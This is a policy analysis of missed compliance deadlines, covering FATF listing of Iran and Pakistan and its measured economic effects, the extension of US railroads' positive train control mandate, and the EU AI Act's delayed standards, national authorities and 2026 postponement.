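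### Iran: an expired plan and countermeasures

Iran was already on the black list when it agreed to an action plan in June 2016, and FATF suspended its call for countermeasures in return. The plan expired in January 2018 with important items unfinished. FATF prolonged the suspension several times, brought back some measures in June and October 2019, and restored the full penalty in February 2020, about two years after the deadline.

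Iran had passed some reforms by then but had not joined two United Nations treaties, the Palermo Convention on organised crime and the convention on terrorist financing. Opponents in Tehran argued that joining would expose the country's support for groups such as Hezbollah. American sanctions had also cut most Iranian banks off from foreign finance, so there was less access left for renewed countermeasures to restrict.

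LatestLY's *North Korea, Iran and Myanmar Continue to Remain on FATF's Blacklist* reports that Iran took a step towards the second treaty in October 2025 by ratifying a law relating to it. FIAU Malta's *FATF Public Statements* (2026) says that Iran sent an update on both treaties in January 2026, but FATF judged Iran's reservations, the parts it declined to accept, too broad. According to the Hong Kong Security Bureau (2026), FATF will consider suspending the countermeasures again if Iran ratifies and implements both treaties to FATF's standards, but Iran will stay on the black list until it completes the whole plan. The countermeasures were still in force in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

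#### Progress buys time

Pakistan and Iran both let their plans expire, but Pakistan reported more finished items at almost every review. FATF seems to give more weight to a late country's progress since the last meeting than to how late it is. Myanmar's case supports this reading. Its plan expired in September 2021 with most items unfinished, and FATF moved it to the black list in October 2022, at the same meeting that removed Pakistan from the grey list. Myanmar faces enhanced due diligence but no countermeasures.

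Politics may also explain part of the difference. FATF decides by consensus, and press reports at the time said support from China, Turkey and Malaysia was enough to keep Pakistan off the black list. Iran had no comparable support among the members.

FATF still uses the same mix of patience and warnings. It put Monaco on the grey list in June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026), and removed it in October 2026 along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that FATF warned Vietnam the same day about slow reform.

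### How a name becomes a cost

The grey list does not require anyone to act, but it leads to what the political scientist Julia Morse, in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, called unofficial market enforcement. National laws require banks to check their customers and to look harder at risky ones, and regulators fine banks that fail to do so. Standard Chartered, for example, paid $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches. The rules do not specify exactly which customers are risky, so FATF's list gives banks a simple answer that they can put into their risk models and defend to a regulator.

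Banks then ask customers in a listed country for more documents, delay their payments or charge them more. Some close the accounts that local banks use to reach the international financial system, because they may not earn enough in a small market to cover the extra checks. Investors may also use the list as a shortcut for judging risk. Local banks bear much of the cost, so they lobby their own government for stricter rules, which banks seldom do otherwise.

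Foreign banks' lending in the Philippines changed little when FATF first put the country on its grey list, but fell sharply later when FATF threatened a more serious listing. Businesses that handle remittances from Filipinos abroad became important supporters of reform. The timing suggests the threat of escalation added to the pressure, though one country's lending can fall for many reasons.

Public listing depends on firms having their own reasons to act on the list. Watchdogs that name AI companies for missing deadlines cannot assume that firms will have such reasons.

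### How large is the cost?

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) used data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Missing data reduced the main analysis to 81 countries, 28 of which had been gray-listed. They compared capital inflows in the quarters around a listing with those in other quarters, allowing for each country's usual level.

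Countries with weak financial-crime controls may lose investment for reasons other than being listed. To isolate the effect of listing, Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible control variables, including interest rates, credit ratings and combinations of them. They used lasso, a statistical method that drops variables with little predictive value, to find those that predicted capital inflows and, separately, those that predicted listing. They then estimated the effect of listing on capital inflows while controlling for both sets.

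Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP around the time of listing, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3 percent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the central estimate is a loss of $1.9 billion a quarter.

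This estimate probably overstates the list's own effect. It covers three quarters on either side of the announcement, and the fall shrinks to 4.8 percent when the window is one quarter on either side. Quarters around a listing also make up only 0.7 percent of the data, so a few countries in trouble for other reasons could influence the result. Inflows tended to recover after the initial drop.

Lagarda and Verastegui, writing for the Inter-American Development Bank, find a smaller effect using later data from 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list. Bank and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the same example. They also looked for a sudden break when FATF publishes its decision, and found that inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This test helps to separate the effect of the listing from the effect of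 bad news that emerges during the evaluation.

The paper's simplest model of bank inflows, which accounts only for common shocks and fixed differences between countries, shows no statistically significant effect. The effect becomes clear once controls are added. This may be because the controls remove real distortions, but the result then depends on choosing them well.

Older studies often found that listing had little effect. Kida and Paetzold cite work by Kudrle that found no systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens, and work by Balakina and colleagues that found no consistent effect on total bank flows in 126 countries. Records from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for payments, show that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad but did not consistently send fewer. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) finds that listing was associated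 with worse economic results mainly between 2008 and 2015. Some indicators improved after 2016, perhaps because FATF by then listed only countries that had committed to a plan, which made listing a less alarming signal.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, reports that banks moved money away from listed countries. Kida and Paetzold put Morse's estimate of the fall at 15 to 16 percent of bank inflows, based on a sample of 39 countries, only ten of them listed. Including the many countries that this sample omits for lack of data reduces the estimated fall to about 2 percent, which is not statistically significant. Banks also have other official lists and detailed information about individual clients, so they may rely on FATF less than governments suppose.

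Together, the studies suggest that listed countries probably lose some inflows, but much less than 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Losses also vary widely between countries. Lagarda and Verastegui find that bank inflows fall by about 2.1 percent in emerging and developing economies, compared with 0.9 percent in advanced ones.

### Listing and new laws

The evidence that listed countries change their laws is stronger. In 2009, according to Morse's talk, about 20 percent of the countries that FATF never listed had strong laws against terrorist financing, and none of the countries it later listed did. Five years after listing, almost all listed countries had such a law, compared with about 25 percent of the others after the same time. Listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one, and those that relied most on cross-border banking did so fastest.

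The gap in reform speed between listed and unlisted countries overstates the effect of naming alone. FATF chose countries partly because they lacked these laws. It then gave them plans that included passing the laws, and it reviewed their progress three times a year. Unlisted countries such as Germany and Brazil, which acted more slowly, faced much less pressure to change. Still, the speed of reform in countries that depended on foreign banks suggests that fear of financial loss mattered. That fear could have influenced officials even if the actual loss was small, because they had to decide before they knew how banks would react.

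### Objections and FATF's answers

Passing a law may not reduce crime. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* reports preliminary findings that terrorism was still increasing in countries three years after they were listed. Those countries might have done worse without reform, because FATF tends to list places where the danger is already high. Morse has found fewer and less serious attacks after countries adopt strong laws, but cautions that the laws may not be the cause. The effect on money laundering is even harder to measure, because there are no good figures on how much of it takes place.

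FATF has responded by putting more weight on whether laws work in practice in its current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years. This makes superficial compliance harder, but it also leaves more to the evaluators' judgement. Pakistan's longest delay was over an item judged this way.

Listing can also harm people who had no part in the failure. Morse notes that Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks may now have one, although rules on bank capital and other pressures contributed. Just Security describes lenders and donors, including the World Bank, treating whole countries as high-risk and suddenly slowing or stopping payments. Lagarda and Verastegui find that only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Because some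 of the loss continues after delisting, late countries have less reason to hurry.

Some countries stay on the list even after doing what FATF asked. Syria and Yemen completed their original action plans in 2014, but war prevented the visits needed to confirm it. Both were still among the 22 jurisdictions in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), published in June, as were Haiti and South Sudan.

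FATF says it does not ask banks to cut off countries on the grey list, or even to apply enhanced due diligence to them. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas repeats this to local firms in its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026), but also tells them to consider the list when they assess risk. FATF describes its rules accurately, but much of the list's power comes from banks being more cautious than those rules require, so FATF benefits from some of the behaviour it discourages.

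In October 2024 FATF changed how it chooses countries for the review that can lead to listing. It now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. It will review the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, and will give them two years instead of one to improve beforehand. FATF expected the change to roughly halve the number of poor countries under review. The new criteria apply to the current round, so their effect on the list will take some years to appear.

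Critics also see political influence over who appears on the list. *Do Things Fall Apart*, a book chapter on FATF's listing, argues that the process has biases that disproportionately affect developing countries. In 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, reportedly credited his government with keeping Pakistan on the grey list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has put Russia on neither list. Morse points out that some foreign money is hidden in the United States, a founder of the system, because of US laws on trusts and property.

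FATF answers that it applies published criteria and that its members decide by consensus. The criteria limit favouritism, since FATF can list a country only if it has poor ratings, and Pakistan had 27 items to fix. But they limit favouritism less once a plan has expired, because no rule sets how many missed dates should lead to the black list.

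## Automatic train braking on US railroads

After a head-on train crash killed 25 people in Los Angeles in 2008, Congress gave American railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control (PTC), which brakes a train automatically if its driver fails to. Nearly all were going to miss the deadline, and in 2015 several warned that they would stop running trains. Congress gave them three more years, and up to two more if they met certain conditions. The railroads finished in the last days of December 2020. At least five people died during the extension in crashes that the system could have prevented.

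### What the law required

Positive train control (PTC) uses radio to link computers on locomotives with trackside equipment and a control office. It checks that a train is within the speed limit and on track it has permission to use. If the driver is about to pass a red signal, the system gives a warning and then applies the brakes. By law it must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position.

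Automatic braking does little to protect trespassers or people in cars at level crossings, who account for about 95 percent of deaths on American railways. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) counts 75 passengers among the 7,695 people killed in the ten years to February 2016.

The 2008 crash happened in the Chatsworth neighbourhood when a commuter train's driver missed a red signal, apparently while texting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had been recommending automatic train control for almost forty years. Congress passed the law within five weeks of the crash. It covered main lines carrying passengers or chemicals that are toxic to inhale, such as chlorine.

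In 2009 the Federal Railroad Administration, the industry's safety regulator, estimated that the system would cost more than $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain, and would prevent about $90 million a year in accident losses. Railroads therefore had little commercial reason to hurry. Downs and colleagues expect demanding rules like this one to need strong enforcement.

### Why almost every railroad was late

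*Positive Train Control* (2015), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, draws on interviews with 29 railroads. Twenty expected to finish one to five years late, and three could not give a date. Only five expected to have the system working on their own tracks by the deadline.

Problems with radio caused some of the delay. In April 2015, more than half of commuter railroads still lacked the frequencies they needed. Freight railroads had put up about 10,000 radio poles without the environmental and historic reviews that the Federal Communications Commission required. The commission asked them to stop in 2013, and they lost at least a year while it worked out a faster review procedure.

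American railroads also run trains on each other's tracks, so their systems have to work together. One large freight railroad had to decide which of the 260 other railroads using its lines needed the equipment. Only two companies made the central servers, and only two made the onboard computers. One small railroad could not get suppliers to return its calls until a large railroad stepped in. Much of the technology was new, and another small railroad found thousands of defects when it tested its system. The regulator was also short of staff, with 13 technical employees to support the railroads, whose safety plans could exceed 5,000 pages.

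Five of the 13 commuter railroads named money as an obstacle, but the large freight railroads did not. Some commuter railroads thought repairing bridges should come first. Of the four commuter railroads that expected to finish work on their own tracks on time, three had received state or federal money.

It is harder to say whether the railroads also started too slowly. Freight companies had fully or partly equipped 2,623 locomotives by 2011 and 13,110 by the end of 2014, with nearly 10,000 still to do. In a statement printed in the Congressional Record (2015), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said the industry had "purposefully dragged its feet". But some of the equipment did not exist in 2008, and the regulator took nearly 18 months to approve the railroads' development plans. Metrolink, the commuter railroad in the Chatsworth crash, chose the same system as the large freight companies and still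 expected to equip its own tracks by the deadline. Its network was much smaller, though, and the crash gave it an obvious reason to put the work first.

The fixed deadline also made it harder to see how late the railroads were. They had filed plans in 2010 and were supposed to update them if their schedules changed. But the regulator could accept a finish date after 2015 only on condition that Congress changed the law, so no railroad had an approved plan with a later date. The regulator was left checking progress against schedules the railroads had already abandoned. The ozone treaty's plans of action avoid this problem by letting a late party file a realistic date while it remains in breach.

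Congress had early warning that railroads might miss the 2015 deadline. GAO (2010) asked the regulator to assess that risk, and in 2012 the regulator told Congress that full installation by 2015 was unlikely. The next year, GAO found that only one of four major freight railroads expected to finish on time. It suggested that Congress let the regulator extend the deadline for individual rail lines if a railroad could show the need, but Congress did not act on this.

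### The warning of a shutdown

In September 2015, railroads warned the Senate of service cuts if the deadline stood. *Freight Railroads May Halt Service Unless Congress Acts* (Lowy, 2015) reports that Union Pacific planned to stop carrying toxic chemicals several weeks before the deadline and long-distance passengers several days before it. The president of BNSF, another of the largest freight companies, warned that its whole network would probably be "effectively shut down". Passenger services would also suffer, because Amtrak and many commuter railroads depend on freight companies' tracks. The head of the Federal Railroad Administration said she intended to fine railroads that missed the deadline.

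The railroads gave a legal reason for stopping. Agri-Pulse (2015) quotes BNSF's doubts about running trains "in knowing violation of the federal law". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Railroads, Shippers, Labor, and Retailers Agree that the Positive Train Control Deadline* (2015) lists concerns about insurance, lawsuits and laws protecting rail workers. These concerns were reasonable. A large railroad could pay the regulator's stated penalty of $25,000 for wilfully failing to finish a section of track and stay in business, but a chlorine leak on a line it was running illegally might have cost it enormous sums.

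The warning was also effective lobbying. Water utilities and farm groups joined the railroads in asking for more time, because cities need chlorine to purify drinking water and farmers need ammonia for fertiliser. Two rail unions also asked for more time. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lobbying undercuts deadline for train safety* (2015) attributed the likely delay to the industry's access to members of Congress.

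Congress passed the extension on 28 October 2015. WHYY's *Congress extends Positive Train Control deadline and the Highway Trust Fund’s insolvency* (2015) reports that Representative Bill Shuster had attached it to a bill that kept federal highway funding going for about three weeks. That funding was due to run out the next day, so anyone who voted against the extension was also voting to let highway funding lapse.

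### The conditions

The new law gave every railroad until the end of 2018, whatever the reason for its delay. The conditions applied to the two years after that, and Reyes (2018), in *Oversight of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*, sets them out:

| What a railroad had to do | By when |
|---|---|
| File a revised plan with yearly milestones | 27 January 2016 |
| Report its progress | 31 March each year |
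| Install all hardware and acquire all radio frequencies | 31 December 2018 |
| Train the staff working wherever the system was already running | 31 December 2018 |
| Begin advanced testing or operation, on most of the network for Amtrak and the largest freight railroads and on one section for others | 31 December 2018 |
| Have the whole system working, including with other railroads' trains | 31 December 2018, or up to 31 December 2020 if it met the conditions above |

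A railroad that met the conditions was entitled to the extra time, but had to promise to finish as soon as practicable. Congress set a firm date for installing equipment, which depended mostly on the railroad's own money and effort. The law was more flexible about getting the system to work with other companies' trains, because that also depended on those companies. The regulator had to check each railroad's progress against its plan at least once a year and could fine it for missing a milestone. It also required quarterly reports and published them on its website.

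Congress weakened this arrangement almost at once. A December 2015 transport law barred the regulator from requiring plans that finished in 2018 and removed its power to approve or reject the plans due in January. Railroads could so choose their own milestones, much as Russia and the United States had chosen their own dates for destroying their remaining chemical weapons.

Smaller railroads also had an easier way to qualify. They could ask the regulator to accept a substitute for running equipped trains in normal service, an advanced form of testing. Fleming (2018), in *Positive Train Control*, reported that 16 planned to do so, 12 of them based on early field or laboratory tests. Moving from field tests to advanced testing had taken about two years on average, so these railroads also risked missing the 2020 deadline.

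### Progress and fines

The regulator's reports, including Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroads’ Progress Toward Implementation of Positive Train Control Systems* (2018) and Federal Railroad Administration's *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (2019), show how the work went:

| Date | Hardware installed | Required route miles with the system in operation |
|---|---|---|
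| March 2016 | 60% | Not reported |
| Early 2017 | 77% | 18% of freight, 24% of passenger |
| March 2018 | 93% | 60% of freight, 25% of passenger |
| June 2019 | Not reported | 87% of all |
| September 2020 | Not reported | Over 99% of all |
| December 2020 | Complete | 100% of all |

Seventeen railroads missed hardware milestones that they had set themselves for 2016. In mid-2017 the regulator fined seven of them, none of which was more than a third of the way to full operation. It sent the other ten, including BNSF and Union Pacific, only a letter. It also fined seven railroads for filing their annual reports late. In 2018 it proposed a fine of $27,904 for each of 13 railroads that had missed milestones for 2017.

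Those 13 fines came to about $363,000, while the project cost the industry about $14 billion. The regulator could have charged the same amount for every day of a violation, or about $10 million a year per violation, but it chose to fine each railroad once. The fines had little visible effect at first. Five of the seven railroads fined for missing their 2016 milestones were still on the regulator's list of those most at risk in June 2018. A sixth no longer needed the system because the Nashville commuter service on its line had cut one train on one day of the week and so qualified for an exemption for lightly used track.

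Naming the railroads that were behind may have done more. From May 2017 the regulator wrote to railroads that had installed too little hardware, and to the governors of states whose commuter lines were behind on installation. Writing to governors made sense because state and local governments pay for most commuter railroads. The number of railroads below the regulator's standard fell from 17 to 9 by August 2018, even though the regulator had raised that standard from 50 percent of hardware installed to 90 percent.

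Federal money also helped. Between 2009 and mid-2018 the government awarded about $932 million in grants, and it lent almost $1.35 billion to the New York and Boston systems. Commuter railroads expected to spend over $3.5 billion in total. Some of this assistance came before the extension, so the conditions were not responsible for everything it funded.

Only four railroads had finished by the end of 2018, and almost all the others qualified for two more years, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020). No other railroad finished between March and December 2019, and the pandemic then disrupted work. But by September 2020 only about 223 miles remained, and on 29 December the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was running on all 57,536 required miles. AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines* adds that all 41 railroads then covered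 had made their systems work together.

The original law had applied to about 70,000 miles. The total fell partly because the regulator let railroads leave out freight lines that would no longer carry toxic chemicals, so the railroads met the final deadline by equipping fewer miles than Congress had first required.

### Deaths while the work was unfinished

In December 2013 a commuter train entered a 30 mph curve in the Bronx at 82 mph and derailed, killing four people. In May 2015 an Amtrak train took a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph, and eight people died. The National Transportation Safety Board said positive train control (PTC) would have prevented the Philadelphia crash. Both crashes show the danger of running without the system, but they happened before the first deadline, so the extension did not cause them.

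Two more fatal crashes happened during the extension. On 18 December 2017 an Amtrak train derailed near DuPont, Washington, after entering a 30 mph curve at nearly 80 mph, and three passengers died. Seven weeks later, in South Carolina, a switch in the wrong position sent another Amtrak train into a parked freight train, killing two crew members. Lincoln Daily News' *Two-thirds of U.S. commuter railroads may not meet crash technology deadline* reports that the NTSB considered both crashes preventable with PTC. Both railroads were installing it at the crash sites but had not yet turned it on.

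It is uncertain whether these five people would have lived if Congress had kept the 2015 date. Several railroads had told GAO that their timetables for installing the system would be the same with or without an extension. The DuPont crash is the clearest example of harm, because the train was making the first passenger run on a new route. The extension made it legal to open that route before the system worked, which the original deadline would have prohibited. But if railroads had stopped passenger trains across the country in January 2016, many travellers would have gone by car, which is more dangerous.

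### Did the threat or the conditions matter more?

One view is that Congress rewarded the threat of a shutdown, which seems to have affected the terms of the extension. The threat probably did not decide whether there would be an extension, since the regulator and GAO had both recommended some flexibility and most railroads could not have finished on time. But the regulator wanted to judge each railroad separately, and the Senate had passed a version in which the transportation secretary would approve or reject each schedule and could not allow a finish after 2018. All four large freight railroads that GAO interviewed preferred a single extension for everyone. Congress granted one, with the possibility of two more years, five weeks before the main effects of a shutdown were due to begin.

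Some evidence counts against the view that the conditions got the work finished. In 2015, before there were any conditions, most railroads already expected to finish between 2016 and 2020, and the last of them finished at the end of 2020. Railroads had installed about 60 percent of the hardware by March 2016, five months after the new law, so they must have installed most of that under the old deadline, which nearly all of them missed.

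Railroads' progress before the deadline at the end of 2018 is better evidence that the conditions for getting more time mattered. If they did, railroads should have put the most effort into whatever they needed to qualify. Passenger railroads increased their installed hardware by 20 percent in the year to March 2018, while the share of their track with the system running rose by only one percentage point. This proves little by itself, because railroads have to install the hardware before they can run the system. But nine commuter railroads had still installed less than 90 percent of their hardware in June 2018, and almost every railroad had either finished or qualified for more time by the deadline. Without a firm date for hardware, some of the slowest railroads would probably have taken longer.

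The conditions also weakened the railroads' bargaining position. In 2015 nearly all of them were late, so they could plausibly warn that the whole network would stop. By the end of 2019 the system was operating on most of the track, and a late railroad could no longer count on the others being late too. Four railroads told GAO they were considering contingency plans in case they or the companies using their tracks missed the final date.

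The effect of the conditions is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe how the railroads would have behaved with an unconditional extension. The conditions probably made the most difference to the slowest commuter railroads, which had letters from the regulator, federal money and a firm hardware deadline all encouraging them to finish. The large freight companies had already spent billions and might well have finished by 2020 without the conditions.

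If Congress had taken GAO's advice in 2013, the regulator could have demanded realistic schedules two years earlier and granted extra time only to the railroads that needed it. Instead, Congress waited to act until two months before the deadline, when refusing more time would have put drinking water and fertiliser supplies at risk.

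## The EU AI Act: lawmakers and authorities that missed their own dates

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. It set fixed deadlines for companies, and earlier ones for the public bodies that had to write the standards and guidance and appoint the supervisors companies would need. Most of those bodies were late. In July 2026, six days before the first rules for high-risk AI were due to apply, an amending law postponed them by 16 months. The EU did not postpone the duties of companies that build general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, and the European Commission has been able to fine those companies since August 2026.

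### Who had to deliver what

The Act's duties start in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring applied from 2 February 2025. From 2 August 2025, makers of general-purpose models had to document them and adopt a copyright policy, and makers of the most capable models also had to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission could not fine them for another year. Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, were due on 2 August 2026.

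The high-risk rules cover two groups of AI systems. The first group is used for sensitive tasks, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan, and its rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The second is used in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, and its rules were due a year later. For both groups, companies must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that a system meets the requirements before they sell it.

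The Act describes these requirements in general terms, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, the authorities presume that it complies. The Commission also had to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Each member state had to name a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that certify some systems before sale. If no such body has approval, a company that needs a certificate cannot get one.

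| What was due | From whom | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts convened by the Commission | 2 May 2025 | Published 10 July 2025 |
| Standards for high-risk systems | European standards bodies | April 2025, then August 2025 | First one published October 2026, others unfinished |
| National authorities | 27 member states | 2 August 2025 | 9 states had named both kinds by June 2026 |
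| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Commission | 2 February 2026 | Not ready by the due date |
| Template for monitoring systems after sale | Commission | 2 February 2026 | Replaced by voluntary guidance, due 2 September 2027 |
| National test environments ("sandboxes") | 27 member states | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 August 2027 |

The code of practice had the shortest delay. It gives makers of general-purpose models a recognised way to show that they comply. It arrived ten weeks late, which left them about three weeks with the final text before their duties began in August 2025, a date the EU did not move. Most of the large developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused. Developers could start on short notice because fines were a year away, and because a handful of rich companies can read a new code faster than thousands of smaller firms can.

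The standards were a bigger problem. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that in May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. The Act was not final until more than a year later, so the committees started work while lawmakers were still changing the text. They missed the April 2025 deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, and they missed that too. By October 2026 only one standard had been published, on companies' quality management.

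### Eighteen states without a full set of authorities

Signs of delay appeared by May 2025, when it was unclear in at least half of the member states which regulator would be designated (Kroet, 2025). *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the designations, found most states behind schedule a week before the deadline. A few days after the deadline, Kroet reported that Germany was among the states that had missed it. Ireland had designated about 15 authorities by September 2025 (Euronews, 2025).

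Progress after that was slow. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted eight states on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026, and three of those entries were still provisional in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* the following month. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu instead tracked whether states had named both kinds of authority. On 17 June 2026, it listed nine that had, twelve that had partly done so and six that had named neither. By that measure, 18 of the 27 states were more than ten months late.

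The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, but national authorities are still needed to enforce the bans and the transparency duties. In August 2026, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported that Denmark had still not designated a supervisor, which left Danes without a national route for complaints (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*).

The European Commission responded mostly with help and encouragement. In mid-2025 it wrote to governments to remind them of their duties and offer support. It supplied a template for states to assess whether their authorities had adequate resources (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities*). It also published the list of contact points, with a dash beside each state that has none.

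The Commission can also open an infringement case by sending a letter of formal notice. It warned on its website that it might do this to states that missed the August 2025 date. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reported that the Commission had announced no such case by 23 April 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has opened one since.

A wait this long would not be unusual. In May 2024, the Commission opened cases against 18 states that had not appointed authorities under the Data Governance Act, an earlier law on data sharing that had taken effect eight months before, according to Agence Europe. But EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that the Commission has only now sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over authorities for deforestation rules that were due in December 2023. The Commission tends to move faster when states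 are late in writing a directive into national law. In September 2026 it sent letters to 18 countries over recently missed dates for electricity market rules alone, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

Civil society groups saw the delay as a choice. In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025), 31 organisations complained that states were missing their dates "as the Commission cheers them on". Most earlier EU cases ended before they reached court, according to Tallberg's figures, which suggests that a round of formal letters in late 2025 would have taken the Commission little effort and might well have led some states to comply.

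### How the Digital Omnibus moved the dates

In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, ruled out any pause or grace period, but on 19 November the Commission itself proposed a delay.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have replaced the fixed deadline for high-risk systems with a conditional one. Once the Commission decided that enough standards and guidance were available, companies would have had six months to comply for sensitive uses and twelve months for regulated products. Without that decision, the rules would have applied in December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

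This tied the companies' deadline to the tools they needed. But the Commission would have judged whether the tools were ready, although it was late with some of them itself, and companies could not have known their deadline until it decided. The law as adopted drops the condition and keeps only the final dates. It differs from the proposal in other ways too:

| Duty | Original Act | Proposed, November 2025 | Adopted, July 2026 |
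|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission's decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the Commission's decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must take measures to support it |
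| Registering systems that a company considers exempt from the high-risk rules | Required | Dropped | Required, with less detail |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse images | None | None | 2 December 2026 |

Companies got the longest delay the proposal allowed for high-risk systems. For sensitive uses, the duties would have started earlier under the conditional version only if the Commission had declared the tools ready before June 2027. That was possible but unlikely, since only one standard had been published by October 2026. Dropping the condition therefore probably reduced public protection only slightly, and it gave companies a date they could plan for. On the other duties in the table, Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, were stricter than the Commission had wanted.

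The dates did not change for the bans already in force, the duties on general-purpose models, the start of the Commission's power to fine the makers of those models, or most of the transparency duties. Cobalt, a law firm, reminded clients that these transparency duties still applied from 2 August 2026, which suggests that some companies had assumed the whole Act was on hold.

The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. Mondaq reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April but were held up by a dispute over regulated products. Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Until a few weeks before the original date of 2 August, companies could not be sure whether the rules would apply then, so careful ones had to prepare for them.

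#### A delay that is permanent for some systems

The high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on sale when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. Delaying the start date therefore exempts more systems. Suppose a company first sells a tool for ranking job applicants in March 2027. The original Act would have required the tool to comply from its first day on sale, but under the new dates it may never have to, as long as the company does not significantly change the design. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) adds that selling one unit before the rules start exempts all later units of the same type and model.

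The exemption's effect depends on how often companies redesign their products. AI software changes quickly, so many of these systems will probably lose the exemption within a few years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For other systems, the exemption rewards a company for selling a high-risk system before December 2027 and then not redesigning it, even where changes would make it safer.

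### Was the postponement reasonable?

Supporters of the delay argue that nobody can sensibly comply with rules whose details do not exist yet. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard can tell a company how to measure it. Without a standard, each company has to guess, and a regulator may later disagree. Parliament and the Council concluded that late standards, guidance and authorities would raise costs too much to justify keeping the original date. The argument for delay is strong for systems that the law requires someone else to certify, because a company cannot do that itself.

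This argument is weaker for the others. Harmonised standards are optional, and a company can show in other ways that it manages risks and keeps records. The EU also had a milder option, which it had already used for general-purpose models: letting the duties begin in August 2026 but delaying the fines for about a year. Companies would have had to start the work, and regulators would have seen where the rules were unclear. But honest companies would have been exposed to lawsuits over duties they could not be sure they had met, which may be why this option was not an obvious choice.

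Critics object that the late parties benefited from their own lateness. The governments that had failed to name authorities also vote in the Council, which approved a law citing the absence of those authorities as a reason for delay. The digital rights group epicenter.works published a letter describing a "vicious cycle of delays" in which, without authorities and national laws, there is no enforcement and people harmed by AI have nobody to turn to.

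A related complaint is that postponement penalised companies that had prepared. A company that hired staff and rebuilt its records for August 2026 bears those costs for 16 months longer than a competitor that waited. The work will still be needed when the rules apply, but the company now has a reason to wait next time. The EU gave companies the extra time without conditions, whereas American railroads had to install their equipment to qualify for the last two years of their extension.

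Some critics did not want the old dates back. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were largely cosmetic. On this view, they only gave the EU more time. If Raposo is right, companies that find the rules too heavy will ask for more changes before December 2027. Those companies now know that the Commission reversed itself less than five months after refusing a pause.

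Whether there is another delay may depend on the standards. In the earlier illustration of credibility, an extension does little harm if onlookers can see good grounds for it. Here they could, because anyone could check that the standards did not exist. The same grounds could easily arise again. Most of the standards were unfinished fourteen months before the new date. The Omnibus urges the Commission to have supporting measures ready "in due time", but does not specify what happens if they are late. The Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due only three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

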